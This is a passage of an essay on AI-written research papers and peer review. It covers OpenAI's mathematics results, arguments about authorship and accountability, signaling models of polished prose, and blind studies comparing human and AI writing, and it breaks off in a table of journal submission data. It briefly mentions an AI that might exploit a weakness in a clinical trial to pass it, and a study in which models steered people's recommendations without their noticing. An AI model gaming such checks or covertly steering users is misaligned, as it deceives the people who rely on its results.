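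The mathematics was better than the writing. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. OpenAI had already conceded in May that a companion paper by human mathematicians gave a "substantially richer picture" than the model's proof alone. An editor who judged these papers by their exposition might have rejected some of the best mathematics of the year.

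OpenAI says its general-purpose model solved the Erdős problem autonomously, with no expert supplying the argument. Creel's explanation of mediocre AI text therefore also seems too simple. He wrote in March that mediocre thinkers produce mediocre work and AI just speeds them up, while experts can coach a model up to their own standard.

These results show how good AI work can be, but a typical attempt is much less impressive. Earlier in October OpenAI had released a batch of 372 results from about 4,000 open problems it had posed to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The Association for Human Mathematics protested that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". In response, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*,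 imagined G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had asked *him* to prove all those strange identities. Aaronson still wants human understanding at the center of mathematics, partly because people who understood the new ideas could put them to further use.

The evidence from economics looks worse for AI. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes an *Economist* report on 1,000 papers from an AI research project called APE. An AI verifier found at least one severe error in 842 of them. A separate check of 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals found a grave error in one in ten. The AI papers appear to have done badly, but the gap between typical human and AI papers is probably smaller than these numbers suggest, because the two checks used different methods and the human papers had already passed the most selective editors in the field.

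### Someone still has to answer for it

Blind review hides the author's name from the reviewers, but the editor knows it, and it appears on the paper after acceptance. Reviewers can check an argument on the page, but they mostly have to trust the author that the survey took place or that the experiment produced the numbers in the table. A proof is unusual because all the evidence for it is in the text, and the proof assistant Lean can check it without anyone having to trust the author. The case for ignoring authorship is therefore strongest in mathematics, and weakens as more of a paper depends on claims that reviewers have to take on trust.

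Even in mathematics, people judge some faults by who committed them, although the faults look the same on the page. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, a mathematician named Wood says the literature already contained very similar ideas that the AI hadn't credited. If a human had known of that work and left it out, she says, it would be "professional malpractice".

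Defenders reply that a named author can take responsibility for text without having worded it, as Kustov did with his essay. Earp calls this "schmauthorship", in which the byline means something like editorship. The paper on the Erdős problem lists only OpenAI as its author, but outside mathematicians checked the proof and put their names on the companion paper. Senior academics have long signed papers that others wrote for them, though this is an awkward precedent because Kustov counts such papers among the slop that predates AI.

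The reply works when the person who signs has checked the text, as the mathematicians had, but it doesn't help a student. Universities that mark exams anonymously hide the candidate's name but still assume that the candidate wrote the answers. A student could check every sentence of a model's essay and accept full responsibility for it, and the teacher still wouldn't know whether the student could have written it. Creel is enthusiastic about experts using AI but thinks some assignments should be AI-free, for the related reason that students have to write badly before they can write well.

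## The case that human writing is evidence of thought and responsibility

Some researchers think papers and reviews are evidence about their authors, much as an essay is evidence about the student. When they read a human-written paper, they infer that somebody thought the argument through and will defend it. A machine-written paper would not give them that assurance, even if its prose were excellent. They argue that authors find holes in their reasoning by writing, that a paper is a kind of testimony, and that prose that took effort is a sign of care. A reader can accept any one of these arguments without the other two.

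### Writing as a way of thinking

An author with only an outline can believe that two findings support each other without saying how. To write the paragraph, the author has to state the connection, and may discover that "therefore" doesn't fit and that the paper needs another experiment. A model working from the same outline will usually produce a smooth transition, and the author may accept it without checking whether the findings support each other.

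The argument applies to reviewers too. Mind Matters (2025) quotes the evolutionary biologist Carl Bergstrom as saying that taking superficial notes and having a model synthesize them "falls far, far short of writing an adequate peer review". Dritjon Gruda, who studies organizational behavior, had recommended letting a model rephrase a reviewer's notes, as long as it doesn't write the whole review. The two may disagree less than it seems, because a reviewer with detailed notes has already done most of the thinking.

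In *The AI Scientist*, a lesson for the public, Bergstrom and West argue that the purpose of research is to produce understanding. Papers only carry that understanding, so they aren't a laboratory's product in the way that televisions are a factory's. Bergstrom and West quote *AI, peer review and the human activity of science*, a 2025 *Nature* essay by Bergstrom and J. Bak-Coleman. Bergstrom and Bak-Coleman don't mind scientists using AI to format a bibliography, but they expect researchers under time pressure to hand over more and more work. Each time, they write, the scientist makes "a tacit admission that the work is not worth doing by the scientist" and gives up a chance to think about it.

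Bergstrom and West also say that automated systems are nowhere near doing rigorous and innovative research, but this year's AI results in mathematics have made that claim out of date. They would object to automating papers even if machines could write rigorous ones, however, so those results don't refute that objection.

In a column for Inside Higher Ed, Warner, the writing teacher, makes a related point about students. When his students exchanged drafts, some complained that a classmate had given them little useful feedback. Warner thinks they misunderstood the exercise, whose main purpose is to give feedback. A student who works out where someone else's draft goes wrong also sees their own draft differently. If the same is true of researchers, automating peer review would deprive them of this benefit even if the comments were just as good.

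People can think without drafting. A mathematician can work out a proof at a blackboard, and a laboratory may settle a paper's argument over two years of meetings before anyone starts writing it. Defenders of writing can reply that a colleague at the blackboard imposes the same discipline by asking about missing steps. If so, the discipline comes from having to state each step to someone who might object, and drafting is only one way to get it.

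An author can get some of this benefit from a model. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, checks her own papers with an AI tool before sending them out, though she is a prominent critic of AI-written papers. She writes in her blog post *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?* (2026) that the best models find errors that authors and their colleagues miss. But an author who pastes in the model's correction without understanding the error doesn't gain what Bergstrom cares about.

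According to The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, neither side of the debate has direct evidence on whether scientists who give their writing to AI understand their own work less well or stop noticing gaps in it. One side has expert opinion and research on students, and the other has productivity data and arguments about equity. A study that tested the question directly would be nearly impossible to run well. The argument that scientists lose something by not drafting their own papers is plausible, but it mostly concerns effects on the author, including any loss of skill. A reader of a single paper is worse off only if the paper still has a gap that drafting would have exposed.

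### Who answers for the claims

Philosophers call it testimony when one person believes something because another has said it. Readers of a paper rely on testimony for whatever they can't check themselves. For this to work, someone has to answer for the claims. In *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, Hullman (2026) defines accountability as being "answerable for a claim", which includes being able to describe its basis and respond to a challenge.

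Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, applies a similar standard to AI systems that can do research independently. Pennock argues that these systems can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute. The scientists who use them must therefore supervise them, disclose what the systems did, and answer questions about the work.

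In September 2026 Hullman and Auyon Siddiq of UCLA turned this concern into a policy that individual reviewers can adopt, the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*. Reviewers who adopt it decline to review papers whose prose appears to be predominantly AI-generated. Hullman and Siddiq reason that reviewers ordinarily assume authors chose their claims deliberately and are prepared to defend them, and that heavily AI-generated prose gives reviewers less reason to assume this. They think volunteer reviewers, whose time is scarce, may choose to spend it on papers whose authors are more clearly engaged.

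Hullman and Siddiq make limited claims for the policy. They accept that AI prose is an imperfect sign of how involved the authors were, and they don't want editors to accept or reject papers on that evidence alone. They recommend no particular detector, and they don't excuse reviewers who break their agreements by uploading confidential manuscripts to one. A reviewer who wants to refuse can copy a short reply that names and links to the commitment. Hullman and Siddiq hope refusals will push journals to find stronger assurance of accountability before sending papers out for review.

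Hullman writes on her blog that she was led to this by a paper for a well-respected general science journal. She spent more than an hour and a half on it, rereading vague sentences and decoding invented terms for basic statistical concepts, only to find that it added very little. She now gets requests to review such papers a couple of times a week. She admits that mass refusals could make peer review much noisier for a while. She also thinks that people who don't use AI or detectors may be worse than chance at recognizing AI text, which is awkward for a policy that leaves the judgment to each reviewer.

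One objection is that people can adopt words they didn't write. Politicians have to answer for promises in speeches their staff wrote, and Kustov stood behind an essay that an AI agent had drafted. In *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026), Jessica Hullman accepts much of this. She says that outside teaching and a few other settings, readers mostly care who controlled the ideas, which is a separate question from who "strung the words together".

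She uses a small model to ask how much the wording reveals about the thinking. Suppose 40% of papers come from authors who do their own thinking and much of their own writing, 40% from authors who leave most of both to AI, and 20% from authors who have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. A detector that almost never errs will flag 60 papers in every 100, and in 40 of those the author left most of the thinking to AI. So a flag raises the probability of that from 40% to about 67%. In general the probability is

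*b* / (*b* + *c*),

where *b* is the share of authors who leave the thinking to AI and *c* is the share who use AI only to write up their own ideas. If *c* is 25% instead of 20%, the answer drops to 62%. Hullman doesn't know the true shares and tells readers to take her numbers with a grain of salt.

Whether 67% is enough depends on what the reader does with it. An editor who thinks rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as passing an unacceptable one should reject only when the probability that the paper is unacceptable exceeds two thirds, so Hullman's example is right at the threshold. A lower probability could justify declining to review, which is milder than rejection because the editor can ask someone else. This justification weakens as more reviewers adopt the practice, because a paper that nobody will review is effectively rejected.

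Putting a name on a text also doesn't guarantee that anyone has accepted it as their own. Bergstrom and West found a 2024 paper on the surgical care of infants in which a sentence breaks off into a chatbot's apology for having no access to patient data. They conclude that no author, reviewer or editor had read it.

Authors who do read the text may still misjudge how much they agree with it. Hullman describes an Anthropic study in which researchers made models favour particular recommendations, then had people use the models for a task. Most of the time people adopted the model's preference, and many thought the recommendation was their own. An author could therefore sincerely defend a claim without having weighed it against the alternatives. People pick up opinions from co-authors in the same way, so the study is a reason for caution about adopted text but doesn't show that authors can't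 make such text their own.

Some critics think accountability is unnecessary once someone has verified a result. Hullman discusses the mathematician Terence Tao's thought experiment about a cancer treatment designed by AI. The treatment has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, but no human understands how the AI found it. Critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would welcome it. Hullman answers that something could still go wrong, because the AI might have exploited a weakness in the trial to pass it. Similarly, if a paper's authors can't explain it, readers have nobody to consult when a claim fails.

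Researchers with questions about an AI-written paper could consult the model that wrote it. Hullman thinks current agents are poorly suited to this because developers don't train them to keep a persistent state, so they have difficulty holding to a commitment or revising their beliefs consistently when challenged, and they have no reputation to lose. Companies could change these limits by building agents differently. Human authors also die or leave the field, and other researchers keep using their papers as long as the papers contain the evidence.

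The testimony argument is stronger for reviews, because the editor has asked for a particular person's judgment. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review*, argues that scientists can't delegate that judgment to machines. Warner agrees, and thinks a journal that substitutes models for reviewers should say so and stop calling the result peer review, whether or not the outcomes are similar. But a journal could satisfy him by changing the name, and authors might be happy with the reviews.

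Hullman's more practical objection is that authors can already get AI feedback themselves, so a reviewer who passes on more of it without being able to check it contributes nothing. She sees value in a reviewer using AI within their own expertise, where they can tell whether a criticism is right.

Conferences can also test accountability without looking at the prose. STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, now requires authors to submit a video explaining their paper. An author could read a model's script aloud, so live questions would be a better test. Once a conference has watched an author defend the argument, it has much less reason to care who worded it. The testimony argument therefore makes a good case for requiring a responsible author but a weaker one for requiring human prose. Hullman and Siddiq themselves say that longer-term solutions shouldn't depend heavily on detecting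 AI text.

### Polished prose as a signal

An editor can't see how carefully an author worked and has to infer it from the text. The economist Michael Spence analyzed this kind of inference in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, employers can't observe ability, but able workers find education easier than others do. If the higher wage for graduates makes a degree worthwhile only for able workers, then only they get one, and employers can use it to identify them even if it teaches nothing useful.

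Polish can work the same way. Let *B* be what polished prose is worth to an author, *c*ₛ the cost of polishing a strong paper and *c*𝓌 the cost of polishing a weak one. Only the authors of strong papers will polish them if

*c*ₛ < *B* < *c*𝓌.

Suppose the benefit of polishing a paper, *B*, is worth 20 hours of work. An author who understands the argument might polish the paper in 10 hours, while one who is confused about it would need 40, so only the first does it. If a model cuts the time to an hour for both, both polish their papers, and the editor can no longer tell from the polish which author understands the argument.

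Polished prose is an imperfect signal of a paper's quality. Suppose 30% of papers are strong, and that 80% of the strong papers and 20% of the weak ones have polished prose. Out of 100 papers, 24 are strong and polished and 14 are weak and polished, so a polished paper has a 24/38, or 63%, chance of being strong. If AI raises the share of weak papers with polished prose to 80%, there are 56 of them, and the chance falls to 24/80, or 30%. That is the same as the share of strong papers overall, so polish no longer helps a reader tell strong papers from weak ones.

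Polish can also become a sign that a paper is weak. Readers may come to associate a certain kind of polish with AI, and careful authors may start to avoid it. If only 40% of strong papers keep the style, a polished paper has about an 18% chance (12/68) of being strong.

| | Strong papers that are polished | Weak papers that are polished | Probability that a polished paper is strong | Probability that an unpolished paper is strong |
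|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| AI polishes most weak papers | 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Many strong authors drop the style | 40% | 80% | 18% | 56% |

In the last case, the editor should prefer unpolished papers. That would probably be temporary, because authors could ask a model for plainer prose. De Vaan's finding about complex prose, covered in a later section, suggests that a reversal has already happened in some journals.

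The best evidence that AI can destroy a signal of this kind comes from job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal and a price. They measured how closely each proposal fitted the job and how long the worker had spent on it. Before language models were common, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely to the job helped a worker as much as bidding $26 less, on bids that ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

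Galdin and Silbert then used the earlier data to simulate the market without any written signals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers were still very slightly better off, because wages also fell. Journals get no such offsetting benefit, since a weak paper takes as much of a reviewer's time as a strong one.

Effort was always an imperfect signal, in both papers and reviews. *AI is driving the cost of polish* gives the example of a well-crafted figure that makes a reviewer more inclined to trust the methods, though a diligent reviewer would read the methods carefully anyway. The editor who writes the newsletter Ctrl. Alt. Tim says that automating reviews sends the message that they are a box to check, but in the comments on Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals*, Mike Gregory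 replies that many human reviewers barely read the paper. An imperfect signal can still be useful. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the correlation between a proposal's tailoring and the worker's ability was only 0.55, but employers relied on tailoring because the other information they could see, such as a worker's reputation on the platform, revealed very little about ability.

Polished prose was also an unequal signal of a paper's strength, which is harder to excuse. Suppose authors writing in a second language polish only 40% of their strong papers, while native speakers polish 80% of theirs. An editor who sends only polished papers to review loses 60% of the strong papers by second-language writers and 20% of those by native speakers. AI can close that gap, but if it also polishes everyone's weak papers, the editor can no longer use polish to tell strong papers from weak ones.

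Whatever replaces polished prose as a sign of quality may also be unfair. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the introduction of an AI tool for writing cover letters on the same platform. The correlation between a tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%, and employers turned to workers' job histories instead, which disadvantages people looking for a first job. If editors similarly turned to publication records, a graduate student with an excellent first paper would be worse off than when editors judged the prose.

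## Whether readers find AI prose worse

A fairer test of AI prose than Munger's "I can tell" is to show readers two passages on the same subject, without saying which one a model wrote, and ask which is better. Researchers have mostly run such tests on fiction. The results depend heavily on who the readers are and how the researchers prepared the model.

### Trained writers against three models

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, recruited 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing. The writers chose admired authors to imitate from a list of 50 that included Alice Munro and Han Kang. For each author, they received 20 extracts from the books, a description of the style, and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain. They wrote passages of 200 to 450 words, earned $75 for each, and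 had no time limit. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 human passages.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from the same instructions. This method, called prompting, gives an already trained model only instructions and examples. For 30 living authors, Chakrabarty and Dhillon also tried fine-tuning, which trains a model further on chosen texts. They bought each author's books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage. They then trained a copy of GPT-4o to turn the descriptions back into that author's prose, leaving the original version of the test passage out of the training data.

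The 28 writers then served as expert judges but never judged their own work. The lay judges were another 131 people with college degrees, recruited through the site Prolific. Three experts or five lay judges voted on which passage in each pair was better written. In a separate task, they also saw the real author's passage and voted on which imitation was closer to its style.

| Pairs in which the majority chose the AI passage | Expert judges | Lay judges |
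|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, writing quality | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Prompted models, closeness of style | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Fine-tuned model, writing quality | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Fine-tuned model, closeness of style | 81.1% | 80.0% |

Experts judged the human passage better written in 82.7% of pairs when the models were only prompted, but preferred the AI passage in 62% after the models were fine-tuned. Chakrabarty and Dhillon write that lay judges "consistently preferred AI writing", which goes a little beyond their prompting results. With prompting alone, lay judges thought the AI passage better written in 84 of 150 pairs, a margin that chance could easily produce, and they slightly favoured the human passages on style.

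The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay judges liked passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who also wrote very long sentences. Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice and the imagery, and they marked passages down for explaining too much.

### The same experts and more general readers

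*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports results from 28 expert readers and 516 general readers with college degrees. The expert data is almost certainly the same as in the first paper, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier result. Both papers have 28 MFA-trained writers, the same 50 authors, 150 and 90 pairs with three experts on each, and identical figures for how far the experts agreed. The second paper adds the general readers, with 19 or 21 judging each pair, and counts every reader's choice instead of the majority's.

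Chakrabarty and colleagues give their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the AI passage with probability *p*, the odds in its favor are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the odds for the human passage are the reverse, (1 − *p*)/*p*. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

odds ratio = [*p*/(1 − *p*)]².

An odds ratio of 1 means no preference, and higher values favor AI. This ratio is the square of the odds that readers chose the AI passage, so 8.16 means they chose it 74% of the time, or nearly three times as often as the human one, not eight times.

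| | Experts, odds ratio | Experts choosing AI | General readers, odds ratio | General readers choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Prompted, style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

The experts' preferences look less one-sided in their individual choices than in the majority votes in the first table. Individual experts preferred the human passage to a prompted model's in 73% of choices, compared with 82.7% of pairs under majority voting. On quality, they preferred fine-tuned AI in 58% of choices (95% confidence interval 52% to 64%), compared with 62% of pairs.

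The prompted models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Experts chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet's passages for quality 43% of the time, but those of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 19% of the time. Claude's confidence interval runs from 33% to 54%, so a model from 2024 may already have been close to the trained writers without any fine-tuning. The claim that experts reject prompted AI prose is therefore fair for the other two models but doubtful for Claude.

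The 516 general readers had a clear but modest preference (57%) for prompted AI prose on quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues point to a similar result from a 2026 *New York Times* quiz, in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI text, though people who choose to take such a quiz aren't a random sample.

General readers agreed with each other very little. The usual measure is Fleiss' kappa,

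*κ* = (*P* − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P* is how often two readers agree and *P*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. On prompted AI, the experts reached 0.41 for quality and 0.58 for style, while general readers managed only 0.08 and 0.10. If chance agreement is 50%, two experts with a kappa of 0.41 agree about 70% of the time, and two general readers with a kappa of 0.08 agree about 54% of the time. Knowing which passage one general reader preferred tells you almost nothing about what the next will prefer. They may have different tastes, or some may not have read carefully, although Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a pair or used AI to write their reasons.

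After fine-tuning, the experts' agreement on quality rose to 0.67, even though their choices were split 58 to 42. They weren't struggling to tell the passages apart. They mostly agreed on which passage in a pair was better, and it was sometimes the model's and sometimes the writer's. (A later section takes up what such agreement implies about the skill of judging.)

### Why fine-tuning helped

Experts compared one human passage with both a prompted and a fine-tuned AI version, so it shows what fine-tuning changed. The human passage imitates the novelist Tony Tulathimutte and describes a man named Kant who comes out to his family, friends and coworkers by email. In the prompted GPT-4o version, the weeks afterwards stretch out "like an overcooked spaghetti noodle", and the last sentence explains the point of the scene. All three experts preferred the human passage to this version. The fine-tuned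 version was cruder and funnier, with a lot of internet slang, and all three preferred it to the human passage. One praised its "idiosyncratic narrative voice".

Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran the passages through Pangram, the detector behind most of the counts in the first section. It flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. A count based on these detectors would therefore miss nearly all text generated by a model fine-tuned in this way.

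Experts liked prompted passages less when Pangram rated them more likely to be AI-written, but general readers did not. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this link among experts, and for practically none of it after fine-tuning. Removing clichés therefore explains some of the improvement, but most of the experts' dislike is still unexplained.

The result favors Read, who suspects that models write badly because of how companies tune them, over Kriss, who thinks the cause is their lack of physical experience. Fine-tuning gave GPT-4o no new physical experience, yet experts chose its prose 58% of the time afterward, up from 19%. (The two figures cover slightly different sets of authors.) The model did borrow the experience of the novelists it imitated, as Kriss could point out, but the MFA writers borrowed from them too.

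The comparison was somewhat unfair to the humans. Chakrabarty and colleagues had ordinary GPT-4o correct the grammar, spelling and "awkward construction/ logical inconsistency" in each passage from the fine-tuned model, and they generated a new passage when one left out required content. The human passages were not corrected. The imitation of Tulathimutte has "fanatasizing", and one of Marilynne Robinson has "status" where the writer clearly meant "statue". Authors who use AI can make the same corrections, so the finished texts are realistic, but some of the experts' 58% may reflect a preference for proofread text.

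Each fine-tuned model also wrote only one passage, which the researchers paired with all three human imitations of that author, so the 90 pairs contain only 30 AI passages. The confidence intervals account for the same reader judging many pairs but not for the small number of passages. A different set of 30 could move the experts' preference on quality to an even split. Their preference on style is large enough that this is less of a concern.

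The results, which pool both groups of readers, varied a lot between authors. Readers preferred the fine-tuned passage for quality 92% of the time for Cheryl Strayed but only 49% of the time for Kazuo Ishiguro. For 29 of the 30 authors, readers more often judged the model's passage closer to the author's style than the human imitation. The exception was Tulathimutte, whose style they thought the model had captured better only 18% of the time, although three experts had liked its version of the Kant passage as a piece of writing. General readers made seven eighths of the judgments, so the pooled results are weak evidence of what experts thought about any one author.

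A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 writers and showed them AI passages they had preferred. Several had thought they could recognize AI writing. One felt "pretty horrified", and another said they had been "looking primarily for just readability". People in other fields do not seem much better at recognizing it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews detection tests, including one in which 63 German university lecturers correctly identified 57% of the AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of the human-written ones. Guessing would have got about half right.

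### Scientific prose

Writing a good methods section is quite different from imitating a novelist like Han Kang. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, tested what is probably researchers' most common use of AI: asking a model to improve a draft. They took passages from 3,000 papers published in 2022 in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. They also asked colleagues and students which prompts they used on their own writing, such as "Please polish the following text". GPT-3.5 then rewrote each passage using one of ten such prompts.

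Twenty researchers in the field each compared 20 pairs, with two researchers on every pair. They chose which version better fitted statements such as "I read this text smoothly and fluently", and said whether the difference was slight or strong. The statements covered clarity, authenticity, trustworthiness and excitement. Authenticity meant that the reader felt connected to the author and found the author genuine.

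| | Average preference for the AI-edited version (−2 to 2) | Effect size (Cohen's *d*) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.44 | 0.38 | below 0.001 |
| Excitement | 0.25 | 0.26 | below 0.001 |
| Authenticity | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.019 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.054 |

The researchers found the edited versions clearer and more exciting. An average of 0.44 is less than half of a slight preference, though, and they preferred the human original in a substantial share of pairs. The gain in clarity is unsurprising because many of the prompts asked for it. The model's edits also made authors seem very slightly more genuine on average, contrary to what defenders of human writing would expect. Raters disagreed on authenticity and trustworthiness, with some clearly favoring the originals and others strongly favoring the edits.

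Miletić and Falk interviewed five of the raters afterwards. The five mostly criticised AI writing, although the ratings overall had leaned towards it. They had guessed which version was AI-written from cues such as punctuation and repetitive sentence lengths, but weren't confident in their guesses. The study is some evidence that researchers dislike the idea of AI prose more than the prose itself, though five people is a very small sample.

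The edited passages also used longer and more complex words, which would worsen their score on a readability formula like those applied to some journals' submissions (covered in a later section). Human readers still found the edited versions clearer.

Miletić and Falk call this a pilot study, and its design probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary editing. They chose their 200 pairs from the 300 in which the edit had changed the passage most, and removed those where the model had left obvious traces. The study also covered only one field and used GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026. But the result is what one would expect if AI editing helps researchers who struggle with English prose. A human researcher had supplied the content in every pair.

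### Why the studies disagree

In earlier comparisons of AI and human stories, some readers preferred the AI stories and others rejected nearly all of them. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (*The Reader is the Metric*, 2025) tried to explain this difference by reanalyzing five collections, with 1,471 texts and 101 readers in total. They report readers' preference for AI text in four of the collections.

| Readers | AI text | Human text | Preference for AI |
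|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | A small fine-tuned model | Film synopses by average writers | 57.6% |
| Literature students | 12 language models | Short stories from the same prompt | 23.0% |
| Literary critics | GPT-4 | Film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | 13.1% |
| Critics and professional writers | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | Stories from *The New Yorker* | 2.2% |

Marco and colleagues think of a reader as adding up a text's features, each with its own weight. In their notation, reader *j* gives text *i* the value

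*U*ⱼ(*xᵢ*) = Σ *w*ⱼ𝒻 *xᵢ*𝒻,

where *xᵢ*𝒻 is how much of feature *f* the text has and *w*ⱼ𝒻 is how much the reader cares about it. Suppose an AI story scores 9 for ease of reading and 4 for originality, and a human story scores 6 and 8. A reader who puts 80% of the weight on ease gives the AI story 8.0 and the human one 6.4. A reader who puts 70% on originality gives them 5.5 and 7.4. The two readers can agree completely about what each story is like and still choose differently.

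To estimate the real weights, they measured 17 features of every story, including sentence length, vocabulary, the spread of topics and how much the mood varies. For each reader, they trained a statistical model to predict which of two stories that reader would rate higher, and recorded which features the predictions relied on. They then sorted the readers into two groups by these features, without using their backgrounds. Most lay readers landed in one group and most experts in the other, while the literature students were split between them. Sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading mattered more to the lay group, and the range of themes, sentence rhythm and changes in mood mattered more to the expert group.

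This explanation is plausible, but these collections alone can't establish it. Each had only one kind of reader, and the experts read the strongest human writing. The business students compared the work of average writers with that of a small model trained for the task, while the professional writers compared *New Yorker* stories with the output of models from 2023 or earlier. The business students might also have preferred the *New Yorker* stories if they had read them, so the difference between the two groups may come partly from the texts.

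Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because both groups read the same pairs of passages. When the model was prompted rather than fine-tuned, experts chose its passage for quality 27% of the time, and general readers 57%. This 30-point gap can't come from differences in the texts. Fine-tuning narrowed it to 12 points by making the prose better by the experts' standards, so differences in both readers and models seem to explain why the studies conflict.

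It isn't obvious which group matters more for academic writing. A paper's readers are experts in its subject, but they read for information, and few are trained to judge prose. The researchers in Miletić and Falk's study noticed clarity most, as the lay judges of fiction did. If most scientists read that way, novelists' objections to AI prose may be a poor guide to how a journal's readers will react.

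### Newer models and longer texts

The models in these experiments are old as of December 2026, and there doesn't yet seem to be a blind test of the newest ones with human readers. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a storytelling tool built with writers, reports that readers have generally found stories written by AI alone inferior, with clichés and predictable endings, but that newer models appear to be improving. The decline in GPT-5.2's writing shows that progress isn't always steady.

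The newest models still have recognizable styles. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) describes a test in which models read stories, news articles and opinion pieces and named the company whose model had written each one. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A style can be recognizable without being bad. The general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment didn't mind prose that a detector could identify, but trained readers did, so they might also object to the newest models' prose.

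Comparing passages in pairs also can't show how similar AI texts are to each other. A reader who sees one AI story may enjoy a plot twist that the model has used in many others. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) cites a study in which AI stories repeated each other's plot elements and human stories rarely did. It summarizes earlier research as finding AI literature "both shallow and narrow".

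Few academics write with a model fine-tuned on a single author, though it would be cheap. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid a median of $81 per author for training and enough output to fill a novel. They found no sign that authors with more books were easier to imitate, but even their smallest collection, Tulathimutte's two books, came to about 890,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Twenty papers of 8,000 words each would come to roughly a quarter of that. None of these studies fine-tuned a model on so little text or on academic prose.

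The passages were also very short, since 450 words is about one page of a paper, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon say that their conclusions don't extend to long texts. A page can read well even if it contradicts another page or adds nothing to the argument. The human writers were MFA graduates paid to imitate someone else, and they may not be especially good mimics. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left out the imitated writers' own passages because judges might have recognized them or found them online. Judges therefore preferred the fine-tuned model to Han Kang's imitators without comparing it with Han Kang's own writing.

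Most importantly for peer review and publishing, the instructions told the writers and the models what each passage should contain. The experiments therefore test prose quality well, because neither side could win by having better ideas. But anyone writing a paper or a review also has to decide what is worth saying, and readers in these experiments didn't judge how well the writers or the models could do that.

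## How AI-written papers fare with editors

The readers in those experiments compared passages whose content the researchers had fixed in advance, but journal editors judge the content too. The fullest record of their decisions on AI-written papers comes from *Organization Science*, a leading management journal. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram on the abstracts of 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026 and compared the AI scores with the editors' decisions. All four authors edit the journal, so they could study rejected papers that outsiders never see, but they were also assessing their own and their colleagues' decisions.

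Pangram's AI score for an abstract combines the detector's confidence that a model was involved with an estimate of how much of the text the model wrote. The score isn't a share of windows because an abstract usually fits in one. Gartenberg and colleagues checked 230 full manuscripts and found that papers with high-scoring abstracts usually scored high overall. The two scores matched only loosely for individual papers, and some papers with human-looking abstracts had a lot of AI text further in.

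The journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than in the same months two years earlier. Papers scoring below 0.15 became less common while every higher band grew, and Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI accounts for nearly all of the increase. The bands alone can't show that, because the growth would have appeared in the same bands if the field had grown for some other reason while its authors took up AI. Some of the AI-written papers must also have replaced papers their authors would otherwise have written themselves.

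The next table covers submissions after ChatGPT's release. The last column is the number of papers sent to review minus the number with a decision.

| AI score of abstract | Papers | Desk-rejected | Sent to review | Rejected after review | Invited to revise | No decision yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | 2,754 | 1,204 (43.7%) | 1,550 | 1,124 | 329 (11.9%) | 97 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 771 | 300 (38.9%) | 471 | 312 | 101 (13.1%) | 58 |
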